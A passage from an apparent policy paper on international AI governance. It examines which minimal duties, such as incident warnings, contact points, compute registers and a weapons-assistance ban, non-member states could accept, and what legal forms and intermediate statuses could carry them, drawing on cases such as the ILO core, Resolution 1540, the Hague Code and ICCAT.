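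This commitment also requires few resources. Kestria needs a reporting rule for its data centres and someone to send a message, but no laboratory. Other governments can check compliance afterwards by comparing the dates, as in the Medicare case, although they will miss any incident that never comes to light. States have accepted a similar duty before. Under a 1986 convention adopted after the Chernobyl disaster, a state that has a nuclear accident on its territory must promptly notify other countries that may be affected.

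Defining a serious incident by its effects, such as deaths, damage to essential services or unauthorised access to government systems, favours no political system. If the definition includes harmful content, some governments will demand reports about criticism of themselves. Warnings should go privately to the affected state, because they can reveal a weakness that other attackers could use. No government is likely to report its own intelligence operations, so the duty to report would in practice cover accidents and private misuse, which are still a large part of the problem.

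Even sympathetic governments have been cautious about promising this much. In the Paris Declaration, two months after Australia learned of the access, the signatories recognised "the value" of sharing timely information on serious incidents and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Stauffacher puts common reporting formats in his voluntary layer. That seems right, since a badly formatted warning is still useful, but the warning itself should probably be a commitment, because states may never send one if it is voluntary.

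Incident reports may also help governments agree on more commitments later. Scholefield and colleagues expect that the public and policymakers may support strong measures only after seeing concrete harm, so they consider reporting procedures crucial.

### Keeping a contact point

A warning is useless if nobody reads it, so each state would name an office that other states can reach at any hour and whose staff know whom to call in their own country. Countries already keep such offices for disease outbreaks under the World Health Organization's regulations, so the idea is familiar to poor states as well as rich ones.

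A state without a contact point harms itself by missing warnings, but it can also harm other states, which may need its help. If a stolen model is running in one of Kestria's data centres and attacking hospitals abroad, only Kestria's authorities can lawfully order the operator to switch it off. Every hour spent looking for the right official prolongs the harm to people in other countries.

This is the easiest duty to check, since anyone can send a test message. Tests are worthwhile because governments can easily name an office and then forget to staff it. The duty does not require any particular form of government, and a small state could give the work to an existing cybersecurity or disaster team. It achieves little unless states also have a duty to notify, and notification works badly without a staffed office.

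### Controlling very large compute

"Control" could mean keeping a register of the largest computing facilities on a state's territory, supervising what customers do with them, or limiting the training runs that the state allows. The result of the test depends on which of these duties the drafters mean.

Almost any state could afford a register, since most would have few facilities to list and some would have none. Scholefield and colleagues also want cloud providers to identify their customers and report how much compute each of them uses. Kestria's data centres presumably record this already for billing, so most of the extra work would be reporting it.

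Supervision, however, would require officials who understand what a training run is for and whether it is dangerous, and Kestria has none. Limiting training runs would also be politically difficult, because the two leading powers are unlikely to accept a limit soon. Supervision and limits therefore belong among the duties of full members.

Other states can check a register from outside, at least roughly. Large data centres use a lot of power and give off heat, so satellites and energy records can help find them, and customs data can help trace the chips. It is much harder to tell from a distance what the chips are doing. A state that filed a false register would therefore risk being caught, while a false report about a customer might go unnoticed.

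The compute threshold largely determines who has to do anything. In the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, the lowest was 10²¹ FLOP (arithmetic operations used in training). Stauffacher's range goes up to 10²⁷, a million times higher. Scher and colleagues give the peak speed of an H100, a widely used AI chip, as 989 trillion operations per second. At half that speed, one chip would reach 10²¹ FLOP in about 23 days, while 100,000 chips would need nearly eight months to reach 10²⁷.

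A low threshold would require international reporting of ordinary university projects, which Kestria could not manage and would probably resent. A high threshold would affect only a few states today, so the others could accept it with almost no burden, but it would have to change as developers learn to do more with less compute. A register of facilities needs its own measure, such as the number of chips or the power supply, and the drafters would again have to choose between a low and a high threshold.

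### Barring help to people who seek mass-casualty weapons

Each state would promise not to help non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, use AI to acquire biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The success of this commitment depends almost entirely on the state that does the least to keep it, since such a group needs only one supplier. The commitment also builds on UN Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004, which already requires all states to refrain from supporting non-state actors who seek these weapons, and to pass laws against such activities.

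The new commitment would make clear that "support" includes AI. A state could not, for example, give such a group computing time or a model trained for the purpose. Stauffacher treats biological misuse as one of the gravest cross-border risks, as do Cass-Beggs and colleagues, and it is hard to think of a government that would publicly argue otherwise.

Compliance is hard to check because other governments can read a state's laws but will rarely see help given in secret. Enforcing a ban also costs more than passing one, and a poor state may need assistance with it. Even so, a clear ban gives police forces a shared basis for cooperation when they find a violation.

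The hardest question is whether publishing an open-weight model counts as helping people build weapons, since those who want to build them can download it. If it does, China and many states that depend on free models would reject the commitment. The Paris Declaration does not answer this question. It acknowledges the risk of someone removing a model's safeguards, but also seeks to preserve the benefits of open-weight development.

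A baseline could ban only help given knowingly. Far more states would accept this, but it would not cover the open publication of model weights, which may be the easiest route to a dangerous model. People who think open-weight models will soon give real help with biological weapons would consider this omission a serious failure. Others would answer that a rule on publication belongs in an agreement among the developers' home states rather than on a list for every state.

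### Not hosting what another state has prohibited

The twelve parties would probably want this commitment most, since it would stop companies from moving to Kestria to escape a ban. Judged by Barrett's criterion alone, it would be a strong candidate for the list.

It fails the other conditions badly. Kestria would have to follow the AI laws of more than 190 states and decide whether each customer's project was illegal in any of them. Other governments would struggle to check this, partly because a project can change during training. The worst problem is political, because any government could write a law at home and require the rest of the world to enforce it. A state might ban models that criticise its leaders, for example, or models built by a rival's companies.

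Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose a better version, a protocol under which no state would allow AI on its territory that poses an unacceptable risk to global public safety, unless the international community authorised it. This prevents one government from legislating for the others. But someone must decide what is unacceptable, and Kestria would want a say in that before it promised to obey. The duty therefore fits full membership, which comes with a vote.

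A much weaker duty could go on the list. If a state tells Kestria that a company is running a banned project there, Kestria could promise to look into the matter and reply through its contact point, but would still decide for itself whether to stop the project. The state that reported the project would at least learn whether the company had moved to Kestria.

| Candidate | Does it need every state? | Can a poor state afford it? | Can others check it? | Is it politically neutral? | Result |
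|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notify an affected state | Largely | Yes | After the event | Yes, if effects define a serious incident | Pass |
| Keep a contact point | Largely | Yes | Yes, with a test message | Yes | Pass |
| Control very large compute | Increasingly, as hardware spreads | A register, but not supervision | Facilities, but hardly their use | Yes for a register | Pass as a register only |
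| Bar help to non-state actors seeking mass-casualty weapons | Yes | The ban, with help for enforcement | Laws, but rarely secret help | Yes | Pass if limited to knowing help |
| Refuse to host what another state prohibits | Yes | No | Rarely | No | Fail |

### The core that the International Labour Organization chose

The International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency in which governments, employers and workers all vote, has tried to reduce a large body of rules to a short universal list. By the late 1990s, it had about 180 conventions. States could choose which to ratify, and many had ratified few.

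In June 1998, the ILO's conference adopted a declaration with four core principles:

- freedom of association and the right to collective bargaining;
- the elimination of forced labour;
- the abolition of child labour;
- the elimination of discrimination at work.

Every member state of the International Labour Organization (ILO) has to respect the four principles in its 1998 declaration because it belongs to the ILO, even if it has not ratified the conventions behind them. The International Labour Conference adopted the declaration by 273 votes to none, with 43 abstentions. Developing countries had feared that richer ones would use labour standards to keep out their exports, so the declaration states that nobody should use it for protectionist purposes. It sets no minimum wage or maximum working week. In June 2022, the conference added a fifth principle, a safe and healthy working environment.

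The ILO's list does not meet all the conditions above. Freedom of association is difficult for a one-party state, which may see independent unions as a threat. No government voted against the list, but more than twenty years later neither China nor the United States had ratified either of the two main conventions on association and bargaining. An item that is not politically neutral can evidently get onto a universal list if the wording is general enough, but some governments then accept the principle and avoid the detailed duties. That would be a poor trade-off for AI, where the hope is to change what states do within a few years.

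### Does a core devalue everything else?

Philip Alston, an international lawyer, criticized the ILO's approach in *"Core Labour Standards" and the Transformation of the International Labour Rights Regime* (2004). He argued that no convincing principle explained why these four standards were in the core and others, such as safety at work, were not. He thought the choice created a hierarchy that let governments neglect whatever was outside the core. He also objected that the declaration contained largely undefined principles, whereas the conventions contained detailed rights, and that it relied too much on promotion and voluntary effort.

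Brian Langille, a Canadian professor of labour law, replied in *Core Labour Rights – The True Story* (2005) that the selection had a clear logic. Workers who are free to organise, and who are not subject to forced labour or discrimination, can press for better wages and safer workplaces themselves. On this view, the core rights give people the means to obtain the other standards.

Francis Maupain, a former ILO legal adviser who had helped to prepare the declaration, argued in *Revitalization Not Retreat* (2005) that the declaration did not weaken existing conventions and placed duties on states that had refused to ratify them. Without it, those states would probably have had no commitments, because the ILO could not force them to ratify. He could also cite a rise in ratifications of the core conventions after 1998.

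Later events partly support both Maupain and Alston. By 2020, every ILO member had ratified the 1999 convention on the worst forms of child labour, which fits Maupain's view that a core can attract states to fuller commitments. But the ILO had begun a campaign for ratification before the declaration, so it is hard to say how much the declaration achieved, and ratification does not prove that fewer children work. The delay over safety at work supports Alston, since the ILO added it to the core only after 24 years, although unsafe work kills people in every country. Still, its addition shows that a core can grow.

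Alston's main fear applies less to AI for now, because the ILO had a large body of detailed law to devalue, while AI has only one binding convention, which is not yet in force. The danger for AI is that a baseline could prevent stricter rules from being written, because a government that has accepted four easy duties can tell its voters that it has dealt with the problem. Nobody can know how strong this effect would be, though a similar one may be delaying the Council of Europe's convention.

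Langille's argument applies to part of the list. Notification, contact points and a register of compute all produce information that governments can use to decide what further rules they need. They might do for AI policy something like what free association does for workers. The ban on helping those who seek weapons has no such role, so it has to be justified by the harm it prevents.

Maupain's reply is most useful for states that will not join a full agreement, since for them a light duty is better than none. It is less reassuring about how an AI baseline would work in practice. The ILO already had nearly all the world's states as members, a permanent staff and decades of experience examining governments' reports. An AI baseline would start with none of these, so it is more important to choose duties that states can check for themselves.

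Alston's complaint about vague principles is a reason to make the commitments specific. "Warn the affected state within three days of learning of a serious incident" is much harder to evade than "promote transparency about incidents". A gap like the one over safety at work would do far more harm with AI, where a list could be out of date in two or three years. The text should therefore set a date for its first review, when states would have to consider what to add and what has stopped being useful.

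## Writing the baseline so that it binds without membership

Suppose the twelve parties to the frontier-model treaty settle on four baseline duties. Each state would warn other states of serious incidents that affect them, keep a contact point, keep a register of very large computing facilities, and not knowingly help non-state actors seeking mass-casualty weapons. The twelve want Kestria to accept these duties without joining the treaty. The legal form they choose will largely determine how soon the duties apply, who can delay them, and whether the members can later change them without asking Kestria.

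### Six legal forms

The simplest form is a separate treaty that contains only the baseline. Kestria would join it by accession and have the same rights in it as every other party, including a say over amendments. The drawback is that this is slow, because governments have to negotiate a text and then ratify it, and parliaments may take a long time to get to a treaty with four modest duties.

Drafters can also divide a larger agreement into a core treaty and optional protocols, which states join separately. The convention that Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose would work roughly like this, but they want its safety protocol to apply to every state eventually, so the separation would be temporary. For a lasting baseline, drafters would put the four duties in the core and the heavier ones in optional protocols. A state can also join a protocol without joining the main treaty, if the protocol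 allows it. The United States ratified two protocols to the Convention on the Rights of the Child in 2002 but has never ratified the convention itself.

The baseline can instead be a chapter of the main treaty that a state may accept without joining the rest. This removes the need for a second negotiation, but the chapter would normally take effect only with the rest of the treaty, so a dispute about inspections could also delay the incident warnings. Negotiators can prevent this delay by giving the chapter its own, lower threshold for entry into force.

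A political code is a text that governments promise to follow without creating duties under international law. *Shaping the Future of AI* (2025), from the British development research programme K4DD, argues that non-binding instruments are quicker to adopt and easier to adapt, and that they attract more participants because breaking them has no built-in consequences. The Pall Mall Process, which deals with the trade in commercial hacking tools, began in 2024 and by April 2025 had produced a voluntary code for governments, the UK Government's *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025).

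A government can also bind itself on its own by making a public declaration. In 1974, the International Court of Justice held that France had to keep its public promise to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Kestria could make a similar promise about incident warnings within days, and no other state could stop it. But such a promise is legally binding only if the government intended it to be. Governments would also probably word their promises slightly differently, so a model text for them to copy would help.

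Finally, the UN Security Council can bind every UN member at once, including those that object, because all of them agreed in the UN Charter to carry out its decisions. Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) notes that such resolutions create law much faster than treaties usually do. A resolution needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States.

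| Form | Speed | Legal force | Who can block it | How states amend it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate treaty | Usually years | Binds states that join | Enough negotiators to defeat the text, or any state whose ratification it requires | By agreement; by default, a change binds only the parties that accept it |
| Core treaty with optional protocols | Usually years for the core, with protocols then or later | Binds states separately for each instrument | As for a separate treaty, but opponents of one protocol need not delay the rest | Each instrument under its own rules |
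| Chapter that a state may accept alone | As slow as the main treaty, unless the chapter can start first | Binds states that accept it | Anyone who can block the main treaty | As the main treaty provides, which may favour members |
| Political code | Often months | None, only political pressure | Nobody can stop willing states from starting | Often by consensus, so one state can block a change |
| One-sided declarations | Days or weeks | Binds a state that intended to bind itself | Only the declaring state | Each state changes its own, with less freedom if it is binding |
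| Security Council resolution | Weeks or months | Binds all UN members where the Council "decides" | Any permanent member, or seven of the fifteen members | By a new resolution, with the same veto |

### What the Vienna Convention allows

A separate treaty raises few legal difficulties, since a state simply joins it. A chapter is harder, because Kestria would be accepting part of a treaty that it otherwise rejects. Under Article 17 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can consent to part of a treaty only if the treaty permits it or the other contracting states agree. Unless the text provides for partial acceptance, any one of the twelve could therefore stop Kestria from accepting only the four duties.

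Under Articles 34 to 37, Kestria can also take on particular duties while remaining a third state. Article 34 requires its consent. Under Article 35, the parties must have intended the provision to create a duty for outsiders, and the outsider must expressly accept that duty in writing. A speech by Kestria's minister praising the treaty would not be enough.

Rights are easier to give than duties because, under Article 36, outside states are presumed to agree to them unless they indicate otherwise. The parties can grant a right to one outside state, a group or all states, and a state that uses the right must meet any conditions attached to it. The twelve could therefore offer incident warnings to every state that keeps a staffed contact point, and Kestria would then gain something by meeting the easiest of the four duties.

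Article 37 makes it harder to cancel an outsider's duties than its rights. Unless the states have agreed otherwise, changing or cancelling a duty requires the consent of both the parties and the outsider. The parties can cancel a right on their own unless they intended it to be permanent. Under a carelessly written treaty, the twelve could stop warning Kestria while Kestria still had to warn them. Kestria would need their consent to give up its duty, so the text should include a withdrawal clause.

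It can also be unclear whether a state that accepts one chapter has become a party to it or is still a third state. By default, the members must notify a party of any proposed amendment and let it take part in the negotiations, but they owe a third state neither. A two-sentence clause can settle most of this:

> Any State may accept Part II alone by notifying the Depositary in writing. Part II then binds that State but does not make it a member of the Organization or an applicant for membership. No change to its duties or rights under Part II, or to the definitions and thresholds they depend on, takes effect for that State without its written consent.

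The first sentence gives the permission that Article 17 requires. Because it requires written notice and shows that the parties meant to bind outsiders, it should also satisfy Article 35 if a court later treats Kestria as a third state. The second sentence protects Kestria's rights as well as its duties. But states may end up with different versions of the same threshold, since each can keep the old one.

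The treaty also needs a provision that keeps full members bound by the baseline if they give up membership. Under Article 44 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can normally withdraw only from a whole treaty, so without that provision a member that left would no longer be bound by the baseline either.

### An open code beside a closed missile regime

The Missile Technology Control Regime is an informal group of states that coordinate their export controls on missiles and missile technology. It admits members by consensus, and India became its 35th member in 2016. Other states can declare that they follow its export guidelines without gaining a vote on them. These "adherents" include Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia. They have accepted the group's own rules, though, rather than a shorter list written for every state.

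That shorter list is in the Hague Code of Conduct, a political code from 2002 that any state can join free of charge. Subscribers promise to exercise "maximum restraint" in developing ballistic missiles, to declare their missile policies every year, and to give advance notice of missile and space launches. They may still own missiles, and they can see the declarations and notices that other subscribers file.

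The Code began with 93 subscribers. It now has 145, according to the *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026), published by Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs. That is about four times the regime's membership. But the regime never aimed to admit every state, and its members must restrict what their companies sell, which is a heavier duty than filing a declaration.

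Many states joined the Code but did not file the annual declaration it asks for. Only about a third of subscribers filed one in 2005, according to *The HCoC at Twenty* (Maitre and Meyzonnade, 2022), though the rate rose to more than two-thirds within a few years. Maitre and Meyzonnade credit a better website and the "Nil Form", a simplified declaration introduced by subscribers in 2004. Their brief comes from an EU-funded project to promote the Code, so they may overstate how much these changes helped. But their explanation is plausible, because the increase came especially from states with no ballistic missiles. There seems to be no recent public figure. If the rate is still about two-thirds, nearly 50 of the 145 subscribers file nothing.

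The drafters of an AI baseline should copy the simplified form, so that a state with no large data centres could complete its compute register by ticking one box.

Some of the states that matter most have not joined the Code, even though entry is open. Maitre and Meyzonnade name China, Pakistan and Iran as states with significant missile programmes that have been reluctant to join. HCoC Project's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* says that China does not send launch notices through the Code. Other governments support the Code without subscribing. In December 2020, 176 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution in its favour, according to HCoC Project's *Jordan takes the Chairmanship of the Code* (2026). More than 30 of them must have been non-subscribers.

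The Code has also been slow to change. The European Union's *EU Statement at the 25th Annual Regular Meeting* (2026) explains that subscribers develop it by consensus at their annual meetings. One government can therefore block a revision. After twenty years, the Code still did not cover cruise missiles, armed drones or certain hypersonic gliders, though consensus may not be the only reason. If an AI code changed this slowly, its compute threshold would soon be useless.

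### A resolution that bound every state

Security Council Resolution 1540, on keeping weapons of mass destruction from non-state actors, took much less time than most treaties. President Bush called for such a resolution in September 2003, and the Council adopted it unanimously seven months later. The resolution, reproduced in the United Nations' *Security Council Decides All States Shall Act to Prevent Proliferation* (2004), requires every state to secure dangerous materials and control their export, in addition to the duties on support and legislation already described.

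The resolution's paragraphs differ in legal force. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organisation, points out that only the first three set out what states "shall" do and so create enforceable duties. In a later paragraph, the Council merely "calls upon" states to report within six months.

Many states missed the deadline. In an early assessment for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, Christer Ahlström found that the reports states did send suggested the resolution had little effect on national laws and practices. He concluded that even a legally binding resolution did not guarantee that states would carry it out.

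Almost all states did submit a first report, but this took two decades. The 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair of the Committee* (2025) counts first reports from 185 of the 193 UN members. Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026) gives the same total the following March. States have followed up much less often. By August 2025, they had sent 539 reports in all, fewer than three per UN member in 21 years. Only two states had sent additional information since March 2024.

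By comparison, the Hague Code, which has no legal force, was probably receiving more than 80 declarations a year by the late 2000s. The comparison is rough, because a report on a country's weapons laws takes far more work than a simplified form. Still, it suggests that more states may submit an easy report due on a fixed date each year than a demanding one under a binding resolution.

An AI baseline would also need contact points. The Council's committee encourages each state to name one for Resolution 1540, and 157 have. In 2024, 42 states named or updated their contacts, which suggests that such a list goes out of date quickly.

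Several governments accepted the resolution's aim but objected to the Council making law for everyone. India's ambassador complained that the Council was assuming "legislative and treaty-making powers" that the UN Charter had not given it (Nambiar, 2004, *Letter dated 27 April 2004 from the Permanent Representative of India*). India would not accept duties from treaties it had not joined, or outside standards that conflicted with its constitution. Pakistan, then a member of the Council, said that the Council "cannot legislate for the world", according to the United Nations record. Its ambassador added that the Council's fifteen members were not representative, and that the Council could not enforce disarmament duties against its five permanent members because they had vetoes.

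According to the United Nations summary of the open debate, South Africa called far-reaching legislation by the Council unjust and unsustainable. The United Kingdom replied that no other body could act with the necessary speed and authority. France argued that the Council was setting goals and leaving each state to choose its own penalties and measures. Pakistan voted in favour after the sponsors revised the draft three times.

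The objection would be even stronger for AI, because the United States and China, which host most large-scale compute, both have vetoes. They could impose a compute register on every other state and then block any response to their own failure to keep one. The ban on helping non-state actors suits the Council better, since it would only have to confirm that its existing ban on support covers AI.

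### A protocol for what some states could not accept

Many European states wanted the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 treaty on cybercrime, to ban racist material online, but the United States considered a ban incompatible with its constitutional guarantees. The negotiators put the subject into a separate protocol, and the United States later joined the convention without joining the protocol.

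The protocol opened for signature in January 2003 and took effect in March 2006. By January 2025, 37 states had ratified it and ten more had signed it, while the main convention had more than 70 parties. So roughly half of the convention's parties had not accepted the protocol. They might have stayed out of the whole treaty if the main text had included the ban.

The drawback of the split is that a state can decline the part that concerns it most. Many of the largest online platforms are American, and the United States has no duties under the protocol. Drafters of an AI baseline could likewise leave open-weight models to a protocol. This would make the baseline acceptable to more states, but the countries where developers publish those models might never join that protocol.

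The Budapest arrangement also differs from a baseline in that it lets states join the main treaty without accepting an extra duty, whereas Kestria wants to accept a few duties without joining the main treaty. The drafters would therefore have to put the baseline in the main treaty or in a protocol open to states outside that treaty.

### Using more than one form

The twelve can use more than one form. They could probably start fastest with a political code, with the exact wording they intend for Part II of the treaty. Kestria could subscribe within weeks and make the same promises binding later without a new negotiation.

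To discourage governments from subscribing only to the code, the text could set a date by which they must decide whether to accept the binding version, though they could still decline.

Stauffacher also wants voluntary cooperation, including common formats for incident reports, to start before there is a binding instrument. He would negotiate the binding rules through the UN's Global Dialogue, as one package with commitments on access to AI, because most states would otherwise see the rules as an attempt to keep them from catching up. That is a serious argument for putting benefits in the final treaty. But if every binding duty has to wait for a settlement on access, a dispute over who pays for computing capacity could delay a binding duty to send incident warnings, which cost very little.

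### How the separation breaks down

Members can still control a baseline that is formally separate from membership. Suppose Part II tells states to report serious incidents "as defined in Annex B", and only full members vote on Annex B. If they lower the threshold from ten deaths to any injury, Kestria has to report more incidents without having consented to the change. Kestria could invoke Article 37, but the members might answer that it agreed to future changes when it accepted a text that refers to an annex they can amend.

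The remedy is to put every definition in the baseline itself, or to refer to a dated version, such as "Annex B as it stood on 1 January 2028". Because AI thresholds become outdated quickly, drafters may prefer a faster rule for technical updates than the written consent in the sample clause. All the states that have accepted the baseline, members or not, could vote on an update, which would then apply to each state after six months unless that state objected. A small ministry may overlook the notice, however, and its state would then be bound by an update it had never considered.

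A shared secretariat or budget can cause similar trouble. The committee for Resolution 1540 consists of the Council's fifteen members, so the other 178 UN members have duties under the resolution but no vote in the committee. In March 2026, it had no chair because Council members were still negotiating who would lead which committee. Only six of its nine expert posts were filled, and the United States complained that one member's opposition kept the experts from attending regional meetings. *1540 in Focus* (2026), from the UN disarmament office (UNODA), reports that the committee had recently published its first technical guide on export controls, more than 21 years after the resolution.

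Members of an AI organisation could do as much damage by cutting a budget line. The text should therefore provide for warnings to go directly from one state's contact point to another's, without depending on a secretariat. The register does need some staff, who should be funded from a separate account and answer to a meeting of all the states that have accepted the baseline. The Hague Code is a cheaper model, though it risks relying on a few donors. Austria handles its documents, and the European Union pays for much of its promotion, for which it approved more than €1 million in December 2025.

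The baseline can also become a hidden condition of membership. Full members should have the baseline duties too, and the treaty can say so openly. But members might quietly use acceptance of the baseline to screen applicants, or describe every state that accepts it as a future member. A government that distrusts the twelve may then refuse even to promise incident warnings, because its rivals would present the promise as siding with the twelve.

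Resolution 1540 is a partial model for binding states without requiring them to join a treaty. Its sponsors assured India, which has never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, that the resolution did not require states to join treaties they had rejected. Paragraph 11 also says that the resolution does not alter the rights and duties of parties to the main weapons treaties. The Hague Code separates its commitments from treaty membership less clearly. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, its subscribers also agree to ratify or accede to three space treaties, which are heavier commitments than the code itself.

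An AI treaty should list every condition for admission in its membership chapter and forbid members from adding more conditions in practice. The baseline should state that accepting it is not an application for membership, and that a state that never joins will keep receiving the warnings.

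## Offering a status between outsider and full member

Suppose Kestria has accepted the four baseline duties. Other states now warn it of incidents, but its government also wants to follow the twelve parties' meetings, send officials to their training courses and buy more advanced chips. It will not become a full member because it does not want foreign inspectors in its data centres. The twelve parties could offer it a status between outsider and full member.

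Many organisations have such a status, but what it involves varies, even when the name is the same. An observer at the UN climate meetings has no duties there, while an observer at the World Trade Organization (WTO) is supposed to open membership talks within five years. WAICO will have observers, but its Council has not yet decided what they can do.

The table compares five statuses by what a state may do, what it owes and what it gets. Besides the climate agreements and the WTO, it covers CERN, the European physics laboratory; ICCAT, the commission that manages tuna fishing in the Atlantic; and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports.

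| Status | Attendance | Voice | Vote | Duties | Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observer at meetings under the Kyoto Protocol or Paris Agreement | Yes, by right | Yes | No | None under that agreement | Information and contacts |
| Observer at the WTO | Yes, if members agree | Yes | No | Open accession talks within five years, help pay the costs | Information and training |
| Associate member of CERN | Most council meetings | Yes | No | A reduced annual contribution | Some jobs and contracts for its people and companies |
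| Cooperating non-member of ICCAT | Yes | Yes | No | Follow the fishing rules, send data, aim to pay half of a member's dues | Can receive a catch limit |
| India under its 2008 exemption from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules | No | Only through talks with the chair | No | Open civilian facilities to inspection, follow the group's export rules | Nuclear trade for those facilities |

None of these states has a vote, even at ICCAT, where a cooperating non-member promises to follow the same fishing rules as a member. The statuses also have different purposes. The WTO treats its observers as future members, but for India and Taiwan the status in between was the only one available. India could not join the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without giving up its weapons, and Taiwan cannot join ICCAT as a state because most governments do not recognise it as one.

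### Observers in the climate agreements

The UN climate convention of 1992 contains general duties, and states join the more specific Kyoto Protocol (1997) and Paris Agreement (2015) separately. The convention's annual conference also serves as the meeting of the parties to both. States that have joined the convention but not the Kyoto Protocol may attend the protocol's meetings as observers (Centre for Science and Environment, *Article 13*), but only parties to the protocol take decisions under it. Article 16 of the Paris Agreement sets the same rules for that agreement. These states don't need the members' permission to observe, and their observer status never expires.

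The United States is the best-known observer to the Kyoto Protocol. It helped negotiate the protocol and signed it in 1998, but President Clinton never sent it to the Senate, which had already voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that put new limits on developed countries but none on developing ones. President Bush rejected the protocol in 2001, and it took effect without the United States in February 2005. At the first meeting of its parties, in Montreal that year, American delegates could follow the debates and speak, but the parties adopted the detailed rules on carbon trading and compliance without them.

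The United States lost little by this. It had no binding emissions target, so it did not need the credits sold on the carbon market. More importantly, it remained a full party to the convention. From 2007, governments negotiated Kyoto's successor in two sets of talks, one for the protocol's parties and one for all the convention's parties, and they eventually adopted the Paris Agreement under the convention. The United States therefore had a full say in the Paris Agreement even though it had refused Kyoto.

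The United States joined the Paris Agreement in 2016, more likely because the new terms let each government choose its own target than because it had been an observer. It has since left that agreement twice, most recently in January 2026, and has announced that it will also leave the convention. Even after leaving both, it could send observers, because both agreements admit any UN member as an observer.

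An AI agreement could use the same structure, with the baseline in place of the convention. Every state that had accepted the baseline could then observe the full members' meetings, so Kestria would hear about a new compute threshold before it affected the companies that rent its data centres. However, a powerful state might use the wider forum to shape the rules while avoiding the duties, much as the United States did.

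### India's exemption from the nuclear export rules

In 2008, the guidelines of the 45-member Nuclear Suppliers Group allowed members to sell reactors and fuel to most countries only if the buyer had accepted international safeguards on all its nuclear facilities. India could not meet this condition because some of its facilities made material for weapons. It had also never joined the NPT, which recognises only countries that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states.

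The United States drafted an exemption for India. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group discussed it for two days in August and agreed to return to a revised text in September, according to Scoop's *US-India civil nuclear agreement* (2008). India's foreign minister restated the country's position in *Statement by External Affairs Minister of India Shri Pranab Mukherjee* (2008). The group adopted the exemption by consensus on 6 September, according to its *NSG Public Statement* (2008). The peace organisation WILPF claims that six governments had openly opposed the deal and gave way under strong American pressure.

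The terms are in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *INFCIRC/734 (Corrected)* (2008). India had undertaken to:

- separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones and put the civilian ones under safeguards;
- accept an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, for the civilian facilities;
- refrain from transferring enrichment and reprocessing technology, which can be used to make bomb material, to states without it;
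- run effective export controls and follow the group's own guidelines;
- continue its moratorium on nuclear tests and work towards a treaty to stop producing material for weapons.

India was already keeping some of these commitments. For instance, it had not tested a nuclear weapon since 1998. In return for its commitments, members could sell India reactors, fuel and related technology for peaceful use in safeguarded civilian facilities. Members had to notify one another of the main transfers they approved, and stricter rules still applied to the most sensitive technology.

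India did not gain a seat in the group. It had promised to follow the group's guidelines but could not vote on them, although the chair would consult it about changes. It later applied for membership, so far without success.

The exemption has no automatic penalty. Rediff's *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document* (2008) noted that the text does not directly mention future Indian tests. If a member thinks something has gone wrong, the members meet and consult, and any member could argue for continuing to trade.

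The Bush administration defended the exemption as a way to bring India into the non-proliferation "mainstream". India's prime minister used the same word in *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Singh, 2008) and welcomed the end of decades of isolation. The practical argument was that India would keep its weapons with or without a deal, but a deal would let inspectors see most of its power reactors instead of only a few of its facilities.

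Critics thought the exemption conceded far too much to India. The Arms Control Association's *Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2008) called the decision "a nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions", and WILPF said it violated the NPT's rules. Most NPT members had given up the right to build nuclear weapons and could buy civilian technology in return. India could now buy the same technology and keep its weapons, so the exemption appeared to reward it for staying out of the treaty.

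The defenders were largely right that India would accept more rules. India has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1998, and its Additional Protocol took effect in 2014. It has also joined the missile regime and two other export control groups, the Wassenaar Arrangement in 2017 and the Australia Group in 2018.

It is harder to judge the critics' fear that imported fuel would free India's own uranium for weapons. SIPRI's estimates of India's arsenal rose from 60 or 70 warheads in 2008 to about 180 in early 2025. But Pakistan's arsenal grew by a similar amount without any exemption, so the imports may not have been the cause.

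The critics have a stronger point about precedent. Once a group has made an exception for one state's friend, it has a weaker case against the next. Pakistan wanted the same terms and did not get them, yet China went on to build more reactors there, arguing that an older agreement covered them.

### Cooperating non-members in the Atlantic tuna fishery

ICCAT has much the same problem as the twelve parties. Members and outsiders catch tuna from the same stocks, so limits on the members' fleets do not protect the fish if other fleets ignore the limits.

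Under the rules ICCAT (2021) adopted, its executive secretary writes every year to each non-member whose vessels are known to fish for the commission's species in the area, and urges it to join or become a cooperating non-member. A government that wants this status must apply at least 90 days before the annual meeting, provide data on its catches and vessels, promise to respect the conservation rules, and explain how it makes its own boats comply. A compliance committee reviews the application, including what other fisheries bodies know about the applicant, and makes a recommendation to the commission. The committee must also be careful not to let in a state that would bring too many boats from elsewhere.

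A cooperating non-member can receive its own catch limit. Taiwan, for example, could catch 459 tonnes of South Atlantic swordfish in 2013, about 3% of the total limit of 15,000 tonnes. If the fleets together exceeded the total for the four-year period, the commission would generally cut both members' and non-members' next limits in proportion.

Cooperating non-members used to receive these fishing rights without having to pay. In a proposal published by ICCAT, Japan argued that this was unfair because rights to fish should be balanced by financial duties. A cooperating non-member now has to confirm that it intends to pay at least half of what it would owe as a member. The payment is formally voluntary, but a state that does not pay must explain why. The commission may also consider a state's payment record when it discusses conservation measures, so a government that cares about its next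 catch limit has good reason to pay.

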